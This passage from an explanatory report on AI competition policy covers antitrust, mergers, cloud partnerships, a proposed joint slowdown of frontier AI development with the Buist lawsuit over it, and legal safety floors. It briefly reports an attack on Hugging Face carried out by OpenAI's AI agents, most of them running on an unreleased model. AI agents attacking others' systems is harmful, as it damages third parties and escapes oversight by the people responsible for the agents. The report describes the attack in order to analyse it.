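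Limits that protect people other than the customer are harder to sell, because an employer who wants to score every call can buy from another provider. The state can forbid such scoring in its own call centres, but it could also do that through its contracts with private providers.

### What the government gains

A government that runs an assistant can learn what people ask it, such as how to challenge a benefits decision or whether to report a police officer. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that US agencies have spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Lockwood asks why only public AI should have strict privacy rules. These conversations are also sensitive when a company holds them, but a government has the power to arrest people.

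The government could also influence the answers. The economist in the Washington Examiner points out that somebody has to decide which sources a model relies on, and that a president could press for it to give more weight to his preferred newspapers. Advocates reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's owner. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir call for political oversight and public participation in running public models. But elections are a slow way to correct slanted answers, and people who rely on the assistant may not notice the slant.

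Apertus avoids much of this because of how it is organised. Universities make the model and publish its training data, so outsiders can look for bias. Ticino and Bajour run it on their own machines, and the federal government never sees their questions. If a later version were politically slanted, they could keep using the old one.

That arrangement would be hard to copy for a public model at the frontier. Publishing its weights would permanently release any dangerous abilities. Keeping the weights secret would leave a very powerful system in the hands of whoever ran the government, which worries researchers who study AI-enabled coups. Sitaraman and Pascal would accept secrecy for the most dangerous systems, because the state has long experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples and is less tempted than a company to release something too early. A model a year or so behind the leaders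 mostly avoids this problem, since other developers will usually have already published something about as capable.

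## Can antitrust law keep AI providers independent?

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, tries to preserve the private rivals that already exist, whereas a public model would add a new one. Its three main tools are merger control, rules on dominance and rules on agreements. Merger control lets authorities block a takeover or attach conditions to it. Rules on dominance, which American law calls monopolisation, forbid a company from using its market power to shut out rivals. Rules on agreements forbid competitors from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and they also affect whether providers may agree to slow down together.

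### Mergers and near-mergers

Merger control would probably stop the leading providers from combining. Under the 2023 US guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it leaves the concentration index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The index rises by twice the product of the merging firms' shares. If four providers have shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent, a merger of the two smallest would raise the index by 200, and a merger of the two largest by 3,200. Either would be presumed harmful, and the companies would have to persuade a court otherwise.

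The law is less clear when a provider is legally separate but depends on a much bigger company. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, draws on contracts and internal documents from three such partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

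The investors received shares and rights to some of the revenue. Some also got exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers also promised to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud service. Anthropic reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Switching cloud companies is also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its software to Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving it 17 months later.

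All three cloud companies sell AI models of their own, so each had invested in a competitor. The partnerships let them see how their partners developed models and how much customers used those models, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. FTC staff thought the deals might make it harder for developers to change suppliers, leave other developers short of computing power, and give the cloud companies information they could use against their partners.

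The staff did not assess whether the deals were legal, so the report changed nothing directly for customers. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, supported it only in part, and his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) described AI as a possible driver of growth and productivity. Anthropic has since begun renting computing capacity from SpaceX as well, so its commitment to Amazon has not tied it to one supplier.

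Large companies can also absorb a small rival without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection, which had built the consumer chatbot Pi, turned to business customers. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that such deals often escape merger rules because no shares or productive assets change hands. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger anyway and cleared it. The European Commission lacked jurisdiction. American authorities have not acted against any of these deals, though Ferguson thinks such deals should need advance approval.

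### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The two companies don't sell competing products, so the purchase would leave the concentration index for chips unchanged. The concern is that Nvidia would own a service that rival chip designers rely on to test their chips and show that popular models run well on them. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that 18 million developers use it.

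According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, the Justice Department wants to know if owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which developers get AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised nobody will need Nvidia chips to use Hugging Face. But Nvidia could keep that promise and still hurt its rivals. For example, Hugging Face could always tune its software for Nvidia's chips first. A rival's chip that would match Nvidia's speed once tuned might then run a new model 20 per cent slower for six months, and the rival would have to cut its price by 20 per cent to match Nvidia's cost per answer.

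Such a promise also depends on who runs the company. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported that Huang's resignation in November made developers wonder whether Nvidia would still support open models. He returned later that month, and 444.hu's *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek megfelelően megy* (2026) quotes the company as saying its plans had not changed. Authorities could approve the purchase on condition that Nvidia treats all chips equally, a condition that would bind any future chief executive.

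The Justice Department's questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* says officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The department had taken no action by late October, so nothing had changed for Hugging Face's users.

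### Dominant products beside AI

#### Google search

In 2024 a US court found that Google had broken antitrust law by paying to be the default search engine on iPhones and elsewhere. The payments kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve. The court's remedies, in force since February 2026, ban exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini assistant, and require Google to share search data and results with competitors. The court did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Google may still pay Apple for a place on the iPhone.

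Shared search data could help other AI providers, because chatbots need an up-to-date index of the web to answer questions about recent news. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that Google has asked the appeals court to exclude companies such as OpenAI from the sharing. Google argues that these companies' products did not exist in the period the case covers and that they are succeeding without its help.

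The government brought its search case against Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. By May 2026 Google still did not have to share any data, because the committee overseeing the remedies had not settled the licence terms, the privacy protections or which companies qualified. Privacy is hard to protect because someone who searches for a rare illness and a street name may be easy to identify. Google has objected that the government's proposed measures go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) explains that the government is appealing too, because it wants to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple. Both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December.

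#### WhatsApp

The European Commission moved faster against Meta. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and in January 2026 users there lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke, leaving only Meta's own assistant. In March Meta let rivals back for a fee that the Commission thought none of them could afford. On 9 June the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced an order to restore free access while the investigation continues, until June 2029 at the latest.

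The Commission considers Meta dominant in messaging apps in Europe. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a dominant company that has never let rivals use its product usually has to open it only if they can't compete without it. Withdrawing access it has already given is easier to condemn. The Commission rarely orders access before finishing a case, but rivals might have closed by the time it reaches a final decision several years later.

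Meta argued that AI assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that its fee had restored their access, but the Commission rejected both arguments (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta also told the Associated Press that OpenAI and other giants would get a service for free that many European companies pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). But European WhatsApp users can easily install ChatGPT's own app, so the order probably matters most to small assistants that few people would look for elsewhere.

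#### Bundled assistants

Dominance rules can also apply when a company sells an assistant as part of a popular product. Suppose a school pays £10 a month per teacher for office software that includes an AI assistant, and a rival assistant costs £8. Using the rival as well would bring the bill to £18, so the school will switch only if the rival is worth at least £8 more to it than the assistant it already has. If the school could buy the software without the assistant for £7, the software and the rival would together cost £15, and the rival would need to be worth only £5 more.

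Microsoft accepted a remedy of this sort in September 2025, when it promised the European Commission to sell its office packages without Teams, its video-calling app, at a lower price. A similar rule for AI assistants would help schools like the one whose Google Workspace contract ties its teacher to Gemini.

Britain has not gone that far. The CMA can set rules in advance for companies it designates as especially powerful. In October 2025 it designated Google in search, which covers the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, Kirkwood (2025) reports that the CMA had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six large technology companies. The CMA worried that these companies might use their existing products to steer customers towards particular AI models.

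None of these cases involves a claim that an AI provider dominates AI itself. EU law presumes that a company is dominant if it has half the market, and American courts usually require a larger share. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar numbers of business customers on Ramp, so probably neither is dominant. OpenAI could therefore announce that it would stop supplying Cursor, even though this resembled what Meta did to the assistants on WhatsApp. When providers compete more evenly, dominance law does less to limit how any one of them treats a customer.

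### What the law counts as harm

Since the late 1970s American courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by whether a company's conduct harms consumers by raising prices or reducing output, quality or innovation. The legal scholar Robert Bork defended this approach in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). By those measures, more automation at lower prices is a success. In the earlier example, a second provider raised the amount of automated work from 40 units to 53 and the combined gain of providers and adopters from 2,400 to 2,844. If the two then merged, a court would count the lost automation as part of the harm.

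Antitrust law covers harm to workers mainly when employers have power over them. In 2022 a US court blocked Penguin Random House from buying a rival publisher because the deal would have reduced advances for writers of likely bestsellers. If merging would let two hospitals in a town pay nurses £1,000 a year less, the nurses' loss could count against the merger. But if the hospitals stayed separate, bought AI from competing providers and cut half their nursing posts, they would break no antitrust rule, although the nurses would lose far more.

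AI researchers are better protected, since a merger of two providers would leave one fewer employer bidding for them.

Antitrust law gives almost no weight to lost political influence. A merger that gave one company more power over legislators would not be illegal for that reason, though some legal scholars think it should be. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argued that low prices can hide a company's growing control over businesses that depend on it. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Tim Wu warned that concentrated economic power threatens democracy. Both point to the law's history. Senator John Sherman, for whom the 1890 Sherman Act is named, compared monopolists to kings.

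A free assistant that everybody relied on would pass an antitrust test based on price while giving its owner enormous influence. Khan has also proposed barring the owners of essential platforms from competing with their own customers. Such a rule could stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling cloud computing to AI developers while competing with them.

Critics such as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp reply that consumers would pay for this approach through higher prices. Judges also have no agreed way to measure political power, so a law against it would give officials more discretion. That could be dangerous. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, a court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. When Reuters asked about the Nvidia investigation, a Justice Department spokesperson said the department would prioritise the advancement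 of "Super Intelligence". President Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, though Reuters found no indication that he was involved.

Even a law aimed directly at concentrated power would solve only part of the problem. Ten providers of equal size would have less influence over a government than one dominant provider, but employers could still use any of them to replace staff.

### Breaking up a provider

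If one provider ever came to dominate AI, a court might split it into competing companies. In both the corner-cutting contest and Gan's model, the second competitor adds more danger than any later one. In the contest, adding a second competitor raises the chance of an accident from zero to one in three.

Splitting one of four providers would matter much less, raising the chance of an accident in the contest only from 43 to 44 per cent. Blocking a merger between two of the four would keep the chance at 43 per cent instead of letting it fall to 40. Antitrust therefore probably reduces safety only slightly when several providers are already racing. Antitrust and safety conflict most when one provider is far ahead, which is also when a break-up would do most to prevent its owners from seizing power.

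A court could instead separate a provider from its parent company, for example by making Google sell Gemini. That would not add a competitor, but it might weaken the incentive that liability creates to prevent accidents. If an accident cost £50 billion, Google could probably pay. An independent Gemini company worth £20 billion could lose at most £20 billion, so liability would give it less than half as much reason to prevent the accident.

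Splitting a provider in two can also make safety tests less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a provider with £6 billion at stake saved £60 million on average by running a £50 million test. If a court divided the provider equally, each half would have £3 billion at stake and save only £30 million, so neither would pay for the test alone. But the halves would start with the same model, so they could share one test for £25 million each, less than each would save, if the rules on agreements between competitors allowed it.

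## Can rivals be allowed, or required, to hold back together?

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement or rule by which rival providers limit the pace of AI development together. When the providers arrange it themselves, it may violate section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Antitrust law usually allows two providers to share the cost of a safety test. It is much less tolerant if they also agree that neither will release a model for six months, because that limits what customers can buy.

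### Why a slowdown may be illegal

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the companies' intentions or whether any harm resulted. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the damage. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output falls into the first group, and that a promise to improve AI more slowly could be seen as such an agreement. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

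A good motive may not protect companies that agree to hold back. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether the danger was real, because the law does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". AI companies that want to slow down together make nearly the same argument when they say that competition pushes them to take risks.

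The ruling leaves some room for safety agreements that make a product more attractive to buyers. A joint standard that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files might bring in new customers, and a court could count that as a benefit to competition. But a standard that stops people from using AI to build a virus mainly protects people who aren't customers. Antitrust law is therefore probably most accepting of safeguards that customers would demand anyway.

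### The request for a waiver

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) emphasised the signatories' admission that no company could risk slowing down alone.

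The corner-cutting contest described earlier shows why they might believe this. With five firms, each chooses a corner-cutting level of 0.44 and can expect 11 per cent of the prize. If all five agreed to keep to 0.10 and did so, each could expect 18 per cent. But if four kept to the agreement, the fifth would do best by breaking it and choosing about 0.35. It could then expect 30 per cent, and the other four could expect 12 per cent each.

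Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack would have been far more damaging with more capable agents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps of his plan:

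- Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But limits on progress need an agreement between competitors, and Amodei acknowledged the legal problem. He asked the government to mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The companies may have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached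 Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, and Elon Musk responded favourably. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

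### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want a court order against the agreement and three times their losses, the usual penalty in private antitrust cases.

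If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their losses would total $240 million, and the companies would owe three times that in damages, or $720 million.

The complaint relies on press reports and executives' own statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence, because it suggests that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

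The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they object to competitors deciding this among themselves. They call the plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that rivals who merely behave alike have not necessarily conspired, and executives who praise the same essay may only share an opinion. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence that the companies were working together, but they could have been sharing safety research without limiting anyone's pace. The plaintiffs also date the coordination from the July letter, which is a weak starting point because US law generally lets competitors petition the government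 together.

Harm may also be hard to prove, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models four days after the plaintiffs sued, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case was at an early stage in the autumn, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described it as new on 8 November.

### Why officials resisted an exemption

Antitrust officials from both parties objected to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chair, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that companies asking for both at once wanted to keep out new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted these companies' sincerity.

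His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law covers dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that antitrust law doesn't forbid genuine cooperation on safety, so there is nothing to exempt. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, thought the existing rules were adequate but offered to meet any company with a specific concern, and his department was considering new guidance. Mondaq quotes all of these officials.

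Kanter and Amodei disagree partly because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Kanter is right that the law lets companies warn each other about an attack or a dangerous flaw. But Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, and it is much less clear that existing law allows those. Khan and Kanter also assume that a company can be careful even if its rivals are not, which conflicts with both the race models and the July letter.

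Critics also suspect a financial motive. Suppose four providers each spend £10 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If all four agreed to halve their spending, each would save £5 billion without falling behind, whether or not it used the extra time to make its AI safer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this argument and notes that the companies are not reliably profitable. It compares the plan to Great Depression proposals for government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that unchecked rivalry could lead to terrible results but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks in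 the meantime.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts and published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November. Nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a law if the technology changes, and thought the engineers' case might bar officials from weighing safety against competition at all. A third wanted rules that companies must meet before release, saying developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public.

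### What each legal instrument would allow

An exemption is only one option. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through approaches that vary in protection and oversight.

The main model for guidance is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. It covered information like malware signatures and ways to block malware, but not prices, output or business plans. Similar guidance for AI could reassure a provider that wants to warn its rivals about a new way to get around safeguards. Extending that guidance to release dates or training budgets would be much harder, because companies compete on these.

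A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. In 2000, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. Neither guidance nor such a letter can stop a private lawsuit like Buist, though a court may find either persuasive.

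The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge such ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages, not triple damages, if they lose a case. Two providers could run a shared safety laboratory under the Act. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a slowdown would.

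Congress can go further, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials would have to take part in any AI agreement and link it to national defence.

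| Instrument | What it allows | Who checks | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Whatever Congress permits, including limits on pace | Whoever the statute names | Full, within its terms |
| Agency guidance | Sharing threats, flaws and incident reports | The agencies, after the event | None, but courts may follow it |
| Business review letter | One described plan | The Justice Department, in advance | None, but courts may follow it |
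| Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Courts, case by case | Single damages instead of triple |
| Outside evaluators | Each company keeps its own promises under observation | The evaluators | Little needed, because no agreement is required |
| Common floor | Every provider meets the same legal minimum | A regulator and the courts | Little needed, because companies are obeying the law |

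The government's informal approval would not be enough. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials cannot give companies immunity by knowingly tolerating what they do. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes the AI guidance that the Justice Department announced on 3 December 2026 as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, which is a different subject from cooperation between rivals.

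Outside evaluators avoid most of the antitrust problem, and they could make it safer for a company to be careful, since it would know whether its rivals were keeping their promises. The largest banks already have government supervisors stationed inside them. But evaluators need independence and access. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, much as borrowers pay the agencies that rate their credit. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

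### How a common floor changes the race

A common floor is a minimum level of safeguards that the law imposes on every provider. In the contest with five firms, a law that held everyone to a corner-cutting level of 0.10 would reduce the chance of an accident from 44 to 10 per cent. Each firm would still win one time in five. All five would still compete on price and quality, as airlines do under common maintenance rules, and could advertise safeguards above the minimum. They could also lobby for the law together without breaking antitrust rules.

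A floor also makes each company willing to do more. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The government could also block a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

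InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei suggests a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic plans to try only 14 days on its own. Anthropic is therefore prepared to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so it is willing to accept some delay alone.

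Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states impose stricter rules. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they followed the rules. Liability matters because a fixed minimum gives a company no reason to exceed it.

Companies can also agree among themselves to stop at the legal minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology that would clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Antitrust enforcement can therefore support a legal minimum by keeping companies free to exceed it.

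Some critics want more than minimum standards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers a halt impractical and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then develop such AI first.

### The floors that already exist

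The European Union's AI Act sets the broadest minimum standards. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw its model.

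California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These laws make companies more open, but each company largely decides what to promise in its framework. If one company promises to pause at a certain danger level and another promises only to think about it, both can comply. thezvi says Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separately. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models.

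The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary alternative. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These promises don't limit output, so they probably carry little antitrust risk, but nobody can enforce them in court. Amodei welcomed the accord and warned that even one company abandoning such commitments would endanger the public.

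A minimum federal standard for AI had little chance in 2026. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and might pass a bill, though Trump may not welcome it.

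### Where a floor fails

#### Weak enforcement

In the contest, a firm that secretly breaks the rule raises its expected gain from 18 to 30 per cent of the prize. If the prize is worth £100 billion, cheating brings in about £12 billion. A fine would have to exceed that even if the regulator caught every cheat, and would have to be about £25 billion if it caught half. Under the EU's limit, a company with revenue of £50 billion could be fined at most £1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The power to block a model is a stronger deterrent, because a cheat who cannot sell the model loses most of the prize.

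Regulators also need to know what companies are doing. thezvi doubts that any requirement for risk reports could be written so that a determined company couldn't game it. A minimum standard that applies only to products on sale would also miss models that companies use internally. Holland & Knight says that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. Amodei's proposal to cover internal training and use would close this gap, but inspectors would need far more access than testing a finished product requires.

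#### Foreign providers

A country's law can bind foreign companies on what they sell there, but not on what they develop at home. If one of the five firms in the contest were beyond the law's reach, it would choose a level of 0.35 and win 47 per cent of the time. The chance of an accident would be about 22 per cent, twice the risk with a floor that binds everyone and half the risk with no floor. Each of the four firms that obeyed could expect 12 per cent of the prize, slightly more than the 11 per cent it would expect with no floor. But they would probably demand an exception because a foreign rival would be winning nearly half the time.

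Amodei's answer is to hold China back by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping remote use of data centres from within China and protecting models from theft. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But China has little reason to join a slowdown intended to keep it behind. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

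#### Burdens that favour incumbents

Complying with rules costs large and small companies similar amounts. If testing and paperwork cost £50 million a year, a provider with revenue of £50 billion spends a thousandth of its revenue on them, and one with revenue of £100 million spends half. Strict minimum standards could therefore leave customers with fewer providers. They could also discourage companies from publishing open-weight models if the law held the companies responsible for how others used those models.

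Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does by reserving its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. That protects newcomers but could also exempt a small provider that releases a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's abilities would cover that provider. Governments could also pay for the tests, so a new company would have to meet the same standard as Anthropic or Google without matching their budgets.
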